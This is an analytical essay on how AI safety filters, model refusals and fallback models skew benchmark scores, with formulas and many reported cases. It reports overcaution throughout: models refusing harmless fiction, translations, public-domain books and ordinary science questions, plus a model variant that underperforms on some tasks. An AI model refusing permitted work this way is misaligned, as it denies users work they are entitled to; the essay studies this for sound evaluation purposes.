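Evaluators can change a template or loosen a format rule, but they usually can't switch off a company's filter. Reported refusal rates for ordinary fiction vary widely with the task. Yu, Knox and Wang (2026), in *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, asked six models 40,800 questions about 400 books and got 30 refusals. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *SHIELD*, gave an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, the first 50 words of each of 50 copyrighted bestsellers, and it refused half of them. A next-token test is much more like the second task.

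Neither figure measures filters alone. Liu and colleagues counted blocked replies together with the model's own written refusals, and most other studies look mainly at written refusals.

### Harmful-looking scenes and copied text

A story can set off a filter because it resembles a harmful request. Many novels include threats, poisonings or break-ins, and a short passage may contain little to show that a character is speaking or that the events are invented.

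A filter can also block output because it matches existing text, as a correct continuation of a published book does. An incorrect continuation is new text, so a copying filter doesn't block it. In tests that ask for long continuations, such a filter therefore blocks correct answers most often.

According to Anthropic's *Why am I receiving an 'Output blocked by content filtering policy' error?*, these blocks generally come from efforts to stop people using Claude to reproduce existing material, rather than from a judgment that the text is offensive. Anthropic acknowledges that they also affect users who didn't want a copy of anything. The company may warn users who try to obtain copyrighted text, and may suspend those who do so repeatedly. This matters to anyone planning to send thousands of passages from recent novels.

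Google Cloud's *FinishReason(value)*, which dates from the period of Gemini 1.5, lists separate stop codes for recitation and safety. An evaluator who records the code for every stopped reply can therefore count the replies blocked for copying separately from those blocked for safety.

Neither page explains how the company's filter recognises a copy. Liu and colleagues built a prototype that shows one way to do it:

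1. The software builds a simple statistical model of the ten-token sequences in each protected work.
2. It compares the user's prompt with these sequences, or the prompt and the reply together. Five matches in a row flag the work, and the software also looks for titles and authors.
3. It checks whether the flagged work is in the public domain, first on Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books, and then through an AI search service.
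4. If the work is protected, the software adds examples to the prompt that show the model when to refuse. The model should decline to copy the text but may still summarise it.

The second step can flag a passage before the model has written anything. A LAMBADA passage of about 75 tokens would be long enough to match, even though the model has to predict only one more word. Whether the model then refused would depend on how it interpreted the added examples.

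Liu and colleagues report that the prototype caused no extra refusals on public-domain books. This is weak evidence of its precision, because the prototype checked text against a collection of copyrighted works, which public-domain books were unlikely to match.

### Reported cases

In a 2024 example from Liu and colleagues, a Claude 3 model declined to give the first 1,000 words of *A Tale of Two Cities* and wrote that doing so would copy copyrighted material. Dickens published the novel in 1859, and it is out of copyright worldwide. The model wrote this explanation itself, so the example is a refusal rather than a filter block.

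Several other cases come from users' posts on Google's forums. People post there when something has gone wrong, so these posts can't be used to estimate how often it happens. In *Completely absurd "Prohibited Content" blocks on literal fiction translations*, a user describes translating a published Chinese fantasy novel, *Versatile Mage*, into Ukrainian. Gemini blocked the requests 20 times in a row. The chapter features a magical fire spirit that can take the form of a child or an attractive adult, and the user suspects that the filter reacted to individual words. The user is guessing, but a filter for sexual content involving children could plausibly mistake these two descriptions for it. Another user replied that Gemini had blocked innocent scenes from Japanese novels, including one of two children huddled under a blanket.

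In *Gemini 1.5 Pro API blocking prompt help*, a writer reports that the model first gave useful feedback on their novel, then blocked a reworded request for more, and after that blocked even "Hello". This may be because the novel was still part of the conversation. If so, an evaluator who sends many passages in one conversation could lose every passage after the first blocked one, and should start a new conversation for each. Figurative language can also trigger refusals. In *Why Does Gemini Misinterpret Neutral Texts as Negative?*, Muhammad_Wildan_Habi reports that an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash refused to translate a few lines of Persian which say that cowardly people rot and brave people burn.

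A more recent case comes from research on interactive stories, in which the reader's choices affect the plot. In October 2026, Koenitz, Barbara and Eladhari reported in *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* that Claude Fable 5 had rejected four harmless prompts as "violative cyber content", and that the label persisted over several attempts. One prompt asked for a plot to fit an existing structure, one for a system of rules and two for puzzles. The benchmark's older text and code tasks contain 44 prompts, so about one in eleven triggered the label. The rate for story passages could be far lower, because this is a small, hand-written set of design tasks, and rules and puzzles may look more like technical material than a page of a novel does.

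Koenitz and colleagues also found that OpenAI's image generator GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital. Claude Sonnet 5, which they used to grade the results, declined to grade two ratings of a puzzle that another model had written. Evaluators who use a language model to extract or judge answers should therefore check for blocks at that stage too.

### Tests built from alarming words

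Researchers have measured over-refusal most thoroughly with short, harmless questions that look harmful. For *XSTEST*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 such questions, such as how to kill weeds in a garden or build a weapon in the game *Minecraft*. They read every reply and separated full refusals from partial ones, in which the model objected but also answered.

Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38 percent of the questions and partly refused another 21.6 percent. Without that system prompt, full refusals fell to 14 percent. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4 percent. Nearly all of these refusals were to questions about the private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number, and GPT-4 refused 52 percent of the questions of that type. Röttger and colleagues attribute the problem to "lexical overfitting", meaning that models react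 too strongly to particular words. Consistent with this, Llama 2 with its system prompt fully refused 24 of 25 questions that named a safe setting such as a game or a sport, often while acknowledging that the setting was safe.

These models date from 2023. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2025) note in *OR-Bench* that the later Llama 3 70B answered nearly all of the 250 questions properly. They built a much larger test by having a language model write harmful prompts and rewrite them into harmless ones that might still be refused. Three other models then voted on whether each result was safe. On the resulting 80,000 prompts, Claude 2.1 refused 73 percent and an early version of GPT-3.5 refused 49 percent.

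OR-Bench contains little about fiction by design. The rewriting model kept turning requests into fictional ones, such as how to steal a car in a film, so Cui and colleagues instructed it to stop. They say they needed artificial prompts because ordinary prompts sampled at random from standard datasets produce "very few refusal cases".

The high percentages therefore apply only to text that researchers chose because it was likely to cause trouble. To estimate a rate for a whole set of story passages, an evaluator also needs to know how many of them look alarming. Let $s$ be that share, $b_1$ the block rate for alarming passages and $b_0$ the rate for all others. The overall rate is

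$$b = s\,b_1 + (1-s)\,b_0$$

Suppose that 5 percent of passages look alarming, and that a filter blocks 20 percent of those and 0.1 percent of the rest, or about 1.1 percent overall. XSTest and OR-Bench provide something like the block rate for alarming-looking text, though only for short questions. They don't provide the share of passages that look alarming, which would be much higher for a collection of crime novels than for comedies of manners.

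### Alarming text with a harmless task

In a next-token test, any alarming words are in the passage, not the evaluator's request. Sullutrone, Vigliermo and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in *COVER*, using two collections of religious texts in English translation, one of hadith (reports about the life of Muhammad) and one from the Talmud. They gave 13 models harmless tasks, such as answering a question about a text, summarising it or translating it.

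Refusal rates varied widely by task. Models that refused more than occasionally did so on an average of 12 percent of question-answering prompts. They refused far more often when asked to translate, summarise or extract keywords, and some combinations of model, task and system prompt reached 100 percent. Llama 2 without a system prompt refused 1 percent of questions, 11 percent of summaries and 31 percent of translations. *COVER* suggests that safety training consists mostly of questions and answers, so models learn less about when to refuse in other tasks. If so, models could also refuse too readily when asked to continue a passage, but *COVER* didn't test that task.

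A system prompt could raise or lower the refusal rate. One that stressed ethics raised Llama 3's refusals on keyword extraction from 0 to 100 percent. Adding a system prompt to Microsoft's Phi-4 cut its refusals on hadith translation from almost 60 percent to 0.

Two choices make these rates higher than an evaluator would see on ordinary text. Sullutrone and colleagues kept only prompts that contained text which an automatic classifier had marked as unsafe. They also generated five replies to each prompt and counted the prompt as refused if any one of the five was a refusal. If each reply has the same independent chance $p$ of being a refusal, the chance of at least one in five is

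$$1-(1-p)^5$$

By this count, GPT-4o mini refused 78 percent of hadith translations under the ethical system prompt, which corresponds to a $p$ of about 26 percent. The 12 percent average for question answering corresponds to about 2.5 percent. The true shares could be higher because prompts differ in how likely they are to cause a refusal, but an evaluator who sends each passage once should still expect a lower refusal rate than the published figures.

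### Asking for the text of a book

Copying is the more direct threat to a next-token test, and the best evidence on it is *LLMs and Memorization* (2024). Mueller, Görge and colleagues asked seven tuned models for text from 40 famous books, 20 copyrighted and 20 in the public domain. They used 29 prompt templates, some of them adversarial, which requested a first chapter, the continuation of a quoted sentence or a particular scene, among other things. The researchers read at least 260 replies per model for each group of books.

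They also measured how much original text each model reproduced, counting only matches longer than 160 characters. The table shows four of the models, with character counts averaged per book across all the prompts about that book.

| Model | Refusals, copyrighted books | Refusals, public-domain books | Characters copied, copyrighted | Characters copied, public domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.6% | 19.0% | 775 | 33,034 |
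| GPT-3.5 | 96.0% | 91.1% | 62 | 2,716 |
| Llama 2 70B | 44.1% | 11.5% | 697 | 1,899 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0% | 0% | 522 | 3,447 |

GPT-4 distinguished fairly well between public-domain and copyrighted books, although it sometimes gave an old book's correct publication date and still claimed the book was under copyright. GPT-3.5 refused nearly everything. For public-domain books, it refused on copyright grounds in 35 percent of its replies and for another reason or none in 56 percent.

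Such rates can change quickly. The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 copied 25,390 characters per public-domain book, more than nine times as many as the November version in the table. Replies from the June versions of both GPT models also often broke off after a few words of copyrighted text, which Mueller and colleagues attributed to a filter. They saw this only seven times with the November versions.

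These prompts all asked openly for the text of a book. A next-token test usually supplies a passage and lets the model continue it. Liu and colleagues come closest to measuring refusals in that setting. They compared prompts that named a book and asked for its first 100 words with prompts that consisted only of the book's first 50 words. The table shows refusal rates for the five models they accessed through companies' services.

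| Model | Copyrighted, asked by title | Copyrighted, given the opening | Public domain, average of both prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 0% | 2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18% | 2% | 3.5% |
| Gemini Pro | 2% | 4% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% | 0% | 17% |

GPT-4o refused 98 percent of requests to quote books by title but continued every one of the same books when it received only the opening. A model's refusals to quote a novel on request may therefore be almost useless for predicting what it will do in a next-token test.

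Claude 3 Haiku was the exception. It refused every public-domain book when asked by title, so its average refusal rate of 75 percent implies that it refused about 50 percent of the openings. That matches its rate for copyrighted books, so copyright status evidently didn't decide which openings it refused. Some of these replies may have been responses to an unclear prompt rather than objections to copying. Liu and colleagues identified refusals by phrases such as "I apologize" and "I'm unable to provide", and a model given 50 words of a novel without any instruction might apologise because the request is unclear. Adding an explicit request to continue the story could lower the refusal rate, or raise it if the model interpreted this as a request for a copy.

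Gemini 1.5 Pro refused 17 percent of requests for public-domain books but none for copyrighted ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that it couldn't tell the two apart. A recitation filter that ignored copyright status could also explain the difference. Models have usually memorised old classics better, so replies to requests for them would match existing text and trigger such a filter more often. The published rates can't show which explanation is right, because Liu and colleagues counted filter blocks as refusals.

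### Asking about 400 books

Newer models very rarely refuse to discuss literature. In February 2026, Yu and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-Plus and Grok-4.1-Fast 17 questions about each of 400 books. People had formally asked American schools or libraries to restrict or remove 200 of these books, and the other 200 were of similar period and genre.

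The 30 refusals amount to 0.07 percent of replies, and 27 of the refusals concerned challenged books. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest refusal rate for challenged books, with 10 refusals in 3,400 replies. Depending on the model, cautionary language such as "mature content" appeared in 38 to 52 percent of replies about challenged books, compared with 29 to 39 percent of replies about the others. The gap was smallest for Claude, at 8.4 percentage points, and largest for Gemini, at 15.3.

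Yu and colleagues interpret this as a shift from refusing to warning. Part of the gap probably comes from accurate answers that were counted as warnings. The gap was largest, at 19 points, when the question was why the book had been challenged or restricted, and it was 2.7 points when the question was what the book was about. Software counted a reply as a warning if it contained words such as "explicit", which a correct answer about a book challenged for its sexual content would often contain.

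The refusal count also depends on software that searched for set phrases. The researchers checked a random tenth of the replies by hand and agreed with 94 percent of the labels, but that sample would contain only about three refusals. The software would also have missed any empty replies returned by a filter. Still, refusals would be common only if the true count were many times higher.

The larger limitation for next-token testing is that the questions were about books, for instance their plots, themes and suitable readers. The study doesn't report how often the models would have continued a passage, so it provides no block rate for next-word tests. It also can't be combined with the 2024 results to show that refusals have fallen. Claude 3 Haiku refused 50 to 100 percent of requests for book text in 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused fewer than 0.1 percent of questions about books in 2026,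 but the difference in task could account for most of that drop. GPT-4o's results in 2024 ranged from 0 to 98 percent on the same copyrighted books.

An evaluator can estimate the block rate by sending the test passages to the service and counting the blocks. Even a count of zero limits how high the true rate is likely to be. If the true rate is $b$, the chance of seeing no blocks in $n$ independent passages is $(1-b)^n$, which falls to 5 percent when $b$ is about $3/n$. So if 1,000 passages go through without a block, the true rate is probably below 0.3 percent for passages of that kind, on that service and at that date.

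### Choosing the passages

Models have often memorised the famous old books that seem safest to test with because anyone may copy them, so reciting the next line of *Moby Dick* doesn't measure how well a model predicts unfamiliar prose.

In Mueller and colleagues' test, GPT-4 copied about 43 times as much text from public-domain books as from copyrighted ones. That difference overstates the effect of memorization, because GPT-4 also refused most requests for copyrighted text. Vicuna, which refused nothing, still copied six to seven times as much from the public-domain books. The researchers think this is because excerpts from such books are more common in training data.

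Memorisation also distorts comparisons between models. Mueller and colleagues found that larger versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna generally reproduced more text than smaller ones. A test on classics may therefore overstate how much better a large model predicts, even when no filter is involved.

A model can't have memorised new fiction written after its training ended, but that fiction is protected by copyright. The author's permission makes the evaluator's use legal, but a filter that checks for copying has no record of that permission. New fiction can also end up in the training data of later models. LAMBADA's passages came from a collection of novels self-published online, and Mueller and colleagues report that GPT-3's training data included books from the same self-publishing site.

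Obscure out-of-copyright books are a reasonable compromise. Models have probably seen fewer copies of them, but their old-fashioned language makes them a poor sample of modern prose. The refusal rates from 2024 may not apply to them, because both studies used bestsellers.

Unpublished stories written for the test avoid both memorisation and matches with existing works. They would also help to show which of the two triggers caused a block. If a service blocks famous passages more often than unpublished ones with similar scenes, copying is the likely cause, but if the rates are equal, the scenes themselves are probably responsible. The drawbacks are the cost of commissioning enough stories and that the company receives a copy of every passage tested.

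An evaluator can check whether a model has memorised any text by asking it for a long continuation and looking for exact matches with the original. Mueller and colleagues cite earlier work on newspaper articles in which chance matches never exceeded about 100 characters, so a longer match suggests memorisation. A lack of matches is harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues point out that a model may copy little because it hasn't memorised a book or because it declines to reproduce it. If it declines, memorisation could still help it guess a single missing word.

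## How should a refused or blocked item be counted?

An evaluator still has to publish a score when a service blocks some of the test items. If the filter blocked a third of them, how the evaluator counts the blocked items can determine the model's rank.

### Three scores and what they assume

Let r be the share of items that the filter blocks, a the model's accuracy on the items it answers, and f the fallback model's accuracy on the blocked items. The full score T, which the model would have earned without the filter, also depends on u, the accuracy it would have had on the blocked items:

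$$T=(1-r)\,a+r\,u$$

The evaluator can't observe u, so each of the usual scores in effect replaces it with a guess.

| Score | Formula | Guess for u | Error (score minus T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | (1 − r)a | 0 | −ru |
| Blended | (1 − r)a + rf | f | r(f − u) |
| Answered-only | a | a | r(a − u) |

The strict score is never too high. The blended score is too low when the fallback model does worse than the tested model on the blocked items. This is likely, since companies usually fall back to a less capable model. The answered-only score is too high if the blocked items are harder for the tested model than the rest, and too low if they are easier.

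Since u lies between 0 and 1, the full score has firm limits:

$$(1-r)\,a \;\le\; T \;\le\; (1-r)\,a+r$$

The limits are r apart. If two models' ranges overlap, their results on the answered items can't show which model would score higher without filters.

Suppose a filter blocks 100 of 1,000 passages in a last-word test. The model gets 630 of the other 900 right, and a fallback gets 60 of the blocked 100 right. The strict score is 63 percent, the blended score is 69 percent and the answered-only score is 70 percent. The full score, which the model would get without the filter, could be anything from 63 to 73 percent. If the model would have got half of the blocked passages right, the full score is 68 percent. But if a copying filter blocked those passages because the model was about to write the right words, the full score is 73 percent and the other three scores are too low.

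Refusals that the model writes itself need to be counted separately. If the evaluator wants to describe the tuned model, u is zero for these refusals and the strict score is correct, but u remains unknown if the evaluator is interested in the model's learned predictions.

### Blocked items are not a random sample

Scores based only on answered items would be fairly reliable if filters blocked items at random. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small test by an individual, shows that blocks can be far from random. The tester sent Claude Fable 5 the first 15 questions from each of eight subjects in the MMLU exam and asked for only the letter of the answer. The filter blocked 43 of the 120 harmless questions, while Claude Opus 4.8 answered all of them.

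The filter blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes. It blocked 11 in virology, 9 in college chemistry and 8 in college medicine, but none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. The tester warns that these figures describe one filter setting at one point in time. The overall rate of 36 percent also depends on the mix of subjects, some of which the tester chose because they were close to topics the filter targets.

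An answered-only score for this test would cover 77 questions. The four subjects without blocks made up half of the original test but would supply 60 of those questions, or 78 percent. High-school biology would supply none.

An evaluator can partly correct for this by calculating accuracy within each subject and restoring the original weights:

$$\hat{T}=\sum_k w_k\,a_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the share of the whole test in subject k, and $a_k$ is the accuracy on the answered questions in that subject. The correction works if, within each subject, the blocked questions are about as hard as the answered ones. It can't help with high-school biology, where there were no answers to count.

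In longer tasks, the model's own actions also affect which items the filter blocks. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reports that on several biology benchmarks, most blocks came after the model had started its analysis. In the median case, it had written about 1,900 tokens and run four commands. The same filter could therefore block two models on different tasks if one opened a sensitive data file and the other didn't.

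Comparing two models only on the items both completed at least gives them the same test. Tessl, a company that sells tools for coding agents, did this for 917 tasks and found Fable 5 ahead of Opus 4.8, 92.9 points to 92.0. The comparison left out 26 tasks that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 completed. Counting those tasks as zero for Fable 5 would put Opus 4.8 ahead, provided it averaged more than about 32 points on them. Tessl acknowledges that the near-tie applies only to tasks Fable 5 did not refuse.

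### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

When Anthropic released Fable 5, evaluators had to choose among these scores in public. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5. Its filters covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, AI development and attempts at distillation, which means training another model on Claude's outputs. Anthropic favoured broad coverage over precision so that it could launch sooner.

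Anthropic's apps told users when Opus 4.8 had answered in Fable 5's place. Developers had to turn on this fallback, but in some other interfaces, including Anthropic's coding program Claude Code, it was automatic and users couldn't turn it off. The software recorded each change of model as a separate event. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* notes that evaluators who used Claude Code had to search the logs to find out which model had answered.

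All three scores assume that the evaluator can count the blocked items, but a safeguard that lets the model answer and makes the answer worse could leave none to count. At launch, the filter for AI development changed the model's capabilities while it was running. Anthropic replaced that design with a fallback by June 11, two days after the release.

#### Artificial Analysis

Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 before the launch with Opus 4.8 as its fallback, and published the blended results. Fable 5 came first on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests, with 64.9 points. Opus 4.8 answered in its place on about 8 percent of tasks, mostly science questions. Anthropic had said that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, but that rate is per session, not per task, and graduate-level science questions are presumably less common among customers than in a benchmark.

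On Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test across many academic subjects, Fable 5 scored 53 percent, more than 7 points above Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 was also Fable 5's fallback and answered 9 percent of the questions in that score. Fable 5 can't gain an advantage on those questions except by chance, so its lead must come from the other 91 percent, where it averages at least 7/0.91, or 7.7 points. If the fallback runs with the same settings as when evaluators test it alone, blending always multiplies the difference between the two models on the remaining questions by 1 − r, where r is the share of questions the fallback answers.

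#### Vals AI

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) also used Opus 4.8 as a fallback because of frequent refusals on biology and cybersecurity questions, but Vals AI calculated strict scores too, which count refusals as failures. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that strict scoring lowered Fable 5's score on the overall Vals Index only slightly, from 75.14 to 74.92 percent. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 questions from the GPQA science test, the score fell from 93.18 to 55.56 percent, and the model dropped from second place to 94th.

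If both GPQA scores describe the same run, the 37.62-point difference between them is the fallback's contribution, rf. The fallback's accuracy, f, can't exceed 1, so the filter blocked at least 37.6 percent of the questions. Fable 5 answered 55.56 percent of all questions correctly without the fallback, so the filter blocked at most 44.4 percent. Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it answered was therefore at least 89 percent (0.5556/0.6238), and the fallback's was at least 85 percent.

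The assumption of a single run may be wrong. A score of 55.56 percent is 110 of 198 questions, but the blended score of 93.18 percent would be 184.5, so at least that score must average more than one run.

Vals AI's *Claude Opus 4.8* reports 92.42 percent for the fallback model, apparently on the same test. If Opus 4.8 did as well on the blocked questions as on the whole test, r was about 41 percent and Fable 5's own accuracy was about 94 percent. Anthropic reports 94.1 percent for Mythos 5, which has the same weights without the filters. The blended score thus underestimated what the model could do by about 1 point, and the strict score by about 39 points. The blended score was close because Opus 4.8 is almost as good at this test as Mythos 5. A blended score would be much less accurate on a test where the fallback model is weak.

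Ordinary error bars don't show any of this. Vals AI's *Methodology* calculates them from the variation in scores across items or repeated runs. The margin of about 2 points on the blended GPQA score estimates the effect of chance and doesn't include the 38 points that depend on how evaluators count a block.

#### Agents' Last Exam

The third group had to handle fallbacks to another model in the middle of a task. *Agents' Last Exam (2026)* presents a benchmark of more than 1,000 long professional tasks. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, its evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35 percent of tasks and that Claude Code then switched to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it completed alone. The pass rate was 17.6 percent on tasks that involved Opus 4.8, and 22.0 percent for the composite.

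These figures don't fit together. With 35 percent of tasks on the fallback, the composite should be

$$0.65\times22.8+0.35\times17.6=21.0$$

A composite of 22.0 would require a share of about 15 percent, and rounding can't explain the difference between that and 35 percent. The 35 percent may include tasks that the composite left out, or the figures may come from different sets of tasks. The benchmark exists in more than one size. Snorkel AI, which helped fund it, lists 122 reference tasks in version 1.1. The composite is hard to interpret until the evaluators publish the number of tasks behind each rate.

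The blocked tasks were no harder than the rest for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It passed 23.8 percent of the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and 24.0 percent of the full set, so it must have passed about 24 or 25 percent of the tasks that Fable 5 didn't complete alone, whichever share is right. If they were no harder for Fable 5 either, the lower pass rate on them came from the switch to Opus 4.8, and 22.8 percent is a better estimate of Fable 5's full score than the composite.

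### Fable 5.1 and later scores

By September, some evaluators were publishing the counts needed to check their scores. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports blended and strict scores for several tests, with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, the blended score was 85.02 percent and the strict score 79.03 percent, or 227 and 211 successes in 267 attempts. The fallbacks took part in 23 attempts and succeeded in 16.

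The same calculation for SRE Bench, where the fallbacks took part in 195 of 262 tasks, gives a very different result. (SRE usually stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running.)

| | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SRE Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks with a fallback | 8.6% | 74.4% |
| Strict score | 79.0% | 10.7% |
| Blended score | 85.0% | 22.9% |
| Answered-only score | 86.5% (211 of 244) | 41.8% (28 of 67) |
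| Success with a fallback | 69.6% (16 of 23) | 16.4% (32 of 195) |
| Limits for the full score | 79.0–87.6% | 10.7–85.1% |

The Terminal-Bench limits are narrow enough to be useful. On SRE Bench, the answered-only score is almost four times the strict score, and the full score could be nearly anything. Fable 5.1 did much better alone than with a fallback, which may be because it is the better model or because the filter stopped it on the harder tasks. The blended score of 22.9 percent mostly measures the fallbacks, although Vals AI lists it under Fable 5.1.

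Artificial Analysis (2026) also scored Fable 5.1 with fallbacks, and the fallbacks produced about 4 percent of the output tokens across its index. This figure isn't comparable with the 8 percent it reported for Fable 5, which is a share of tasks. A blocked question with a short answer adds very little to a share of tokens but counts as a full item in the score.

Small differences between models' scores may therefore depend on the fallback. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports index scores of 61 for Claude Opus 5 and 60 for Fable 5 "with fallback". Opus 5 had narrower filters and didn't use the fallback for questions about biology, chemistry and life sciences, so the two scores include different numbers of answers from another model.

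Changes to safeguards can also change a model's score even if its name stays the same. After Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and re-released it with added safeguards, Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* found that the model's score on APEX-SWE, a software engineering test, had fallen by about 10 points to 54.8 percent. Nearly all of the loss came from tasks that involved diagnosing faults from the records of running software, where the score fell from 69.67 to 50.33 percent. The score on a separate test of office work barely changed.

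### Software settings that change the score

Inspect, the testing software from the UK government's AI Security Institute, can produce either a strict or a blended score. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains that, by default, a blocked item usually scores zero and looks the same as a genuine failure. This gives a strict score that doesn't reveal r. Evaluators can instead have Inspect report an error at each refusal, or name up to three fallback models and have it record which model answered.

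Retries change the score too. Some of Inspect's agents stop after one refusal, while others retry up to three times. If each attempt had an independent 20 percent chance of being blocked, four attempts would leave 0.2⁴, or 0.16 percent, of items blocked. Retrying helps much less when the filter reacts to the same words every time, and Anthropic warns that resending a refused request to the same model usually produces another refusal.

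Even with a fallback switched on, some items may remain unanswered. In Anthropic's default setting, the service retries a request only if the company recommends another model for that category of block. If the fallback model is overloaded, the evaluator gets the original refusal. The blended score then becomes

$$(1-r)\,a+r\,g\,f$$

where g is the share of blocked items that a fallback answers and f is its accuracy on those items. An evaluator who runs a large test too fast could lower g, and with it the score.

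Anthropic's filter can block prompts that ask the model to include its reasoning in the reply, such as in a scratchpad section or a "reasoning" field in JSON. Many evaluators use such fields to let a model work through a problem before it answers. This category of block has no recommended fallback, and Anthropic advises changing the prompt instead of retrying. A request for a short explanation is less likely to be blocked.

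For about an hour after a switch to a fallback model, Anthropic may send later requests in the same conversation straight to that model without trying the requested one first. An evaluator who puts several passages into one conversation could therefore get the fallback model's answers for all the remaining passages. Those responses name the model that answered but lack the usual marker for a switch, because no model declined that turn.

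If a reply is blocked partway through while the service is streaming it, the fallback model continues from what the first model wrote. If the service sends only finished replies, the fallback model starts again without seeing the earlier attempt. Streaming can therefore produce an answer written by two models, and its score doesn't measure the accuracy of either model alone.

### Why refusal rates misrank models

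Readers need r to interpret a score, but ranking models by refusal rate can mislead them. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 prompts about protein design. Each set of three prompts asked for the same kind of work on different proteins: a harmless human protein, one from a more dangerous organism, and a "dual-use" one such as a toxin. The study sent each prompt five times and used three other language models to classify most of the replies.

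Youden's J, here the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the rate on harmless ones, measures how well each model distinguished the groups. A model scores zero if it refuses everything or refuses nothing. The table gives refusal rates in percent for six of the models.

| Model | Harmless | Dual-use | All prompts | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5 | 95.3 | 94.6 | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6 | 100.0 | 90.9 | 0.23 |
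| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3 | 100.0 | 75.0 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9 | 87.7 | 65.8 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0 | 81.7 | 46.3 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.01 |

Grok 4.20 ranked seventh by overall refusal rate but distinguished the groups best. Kimi K2.6 refused most often and hardly distinguished them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than Opus 4.6, but almost all of the increase came from harmless prompts, since Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt.

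Youden's J depends on what the researchers think a model should refuse. Their dual-use prompts described legitimate research, so a model that answered them was not necessarily unsafe. For a next-token test on ordinary text, the relevant column is the one for harmless prompts, which changes the models' ranking again. GPT-5.5 refused fewer prompts overall than Opus 4.6 but far more of the harmless ones.

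A refusal rate also counts both the model's own refusals and the filter's blocks. For Anthropic's models, 99.8 percent of refusals had the same recorded reason, a safety policy. In a follow-up with different system prompts, the refusal rates of two Anthropic models varied by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of three other companies' models varied by 26.7 to 86.7 points. Weidener and colleagues therefore attribute the high rates to Anthropic's whole service, not to the weights alone. If the model wrote the refusal, an evaluator may be able to get an answer by rewording the prompt, but rewording is much less likely to work against a filter that blocks a topic regardless of the wording around it.

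### Testing without the safeguards

Developers can avoid guessing u by running the same model without its filters. Anthropic did this on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Mythos 5, which ran without the filters, scored 88.0 percent. Fable 5, which ran with them, scored 84.3 percent, with Opus 4.8 taking over in 20.9 percent of attempts. Opus 4.8 alone scored 82.7 percent. If Mythos 5 and Fable 5 did equally well in the attempts without a block, the 3.7-point gap came from the blocked attempts, where Mythos 5 must have scored about 3.7/0.209, or 18, points higher than Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 taking over. This estimate is rough because 3.7 points is only about 16 of 445 attempts.

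The two versions scored nearly the same on tests where the filter rarely reacted. On SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test, Mythos 5 scored 80.3 percent and Fable 5 scored 80 percent. ProgramBench asks a model to rebuild a program from its compiled form. The cybersecurity filter blocks such tasks, so Anthropic published no separate result for Fable 5. With r at 1, a strict score would be zero, a blended score would come entirely from Opus 4.8, and an answered-only score would be undefined.

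Switching off a filter doesn't change the model's weights, so the model still refuses some requests itself. For several biological and chemical risk tests, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version with the training to refuse harmful requests removed. This version provides answers that the released model would withhold, but it's an imperfect control because it came from an earlier stage of training and Anthropic didn't directly compare its performance with the final model's. It also still showed some tendency to refuse or underperform on a small fraction of harmful or dual-use biology tasks.

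Most outsiders can't run either version. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to vetted partners, and it gives selected external testers versions with or without the refusal training. Everyone else must rely on what Anthropic and those testers publish, or on limits calculated from Fable 5's answers.

The public can't use the unfiltered model, which is a good reason not to advertise Fable 5 with Mythos 5's score. Risk assessors still need that score because filters can fail. Anthropic considers its cybersecurity safeguards extremely difficult but not impossible to break. It also thinks a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5's unfiltered biological capabilities, for instance by stealing the weights. On cybersecurity tests, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 because Opus 4.8 answers the flagged requests. A risk assessment based on those results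 would miss what a thief could do with the stolen model. In its later system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again gives cybersecurity results for the Mythos version, which did substantially better than Opus 5 on almost all tests.

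## Can base and tuned models be scored on one scale?

An evaluator who can download both models can compare their losses on the same words of the same stories. Dividing each loss by the text's length in bytes makes the losses comparable even if the models split text into different tokens. Prompt formats are harder to deal with, because a base model and a tuned model may do best in different ones. If a chat service returns only text, an evaluator can't calculate a loss from its answers.

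### Five ways to score an answer

Let x be the passage and a a possible continuation of n tokens. Each rule starts from the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities:

$$\ell(a)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log P(a_j \mid x, a_{<j})$$

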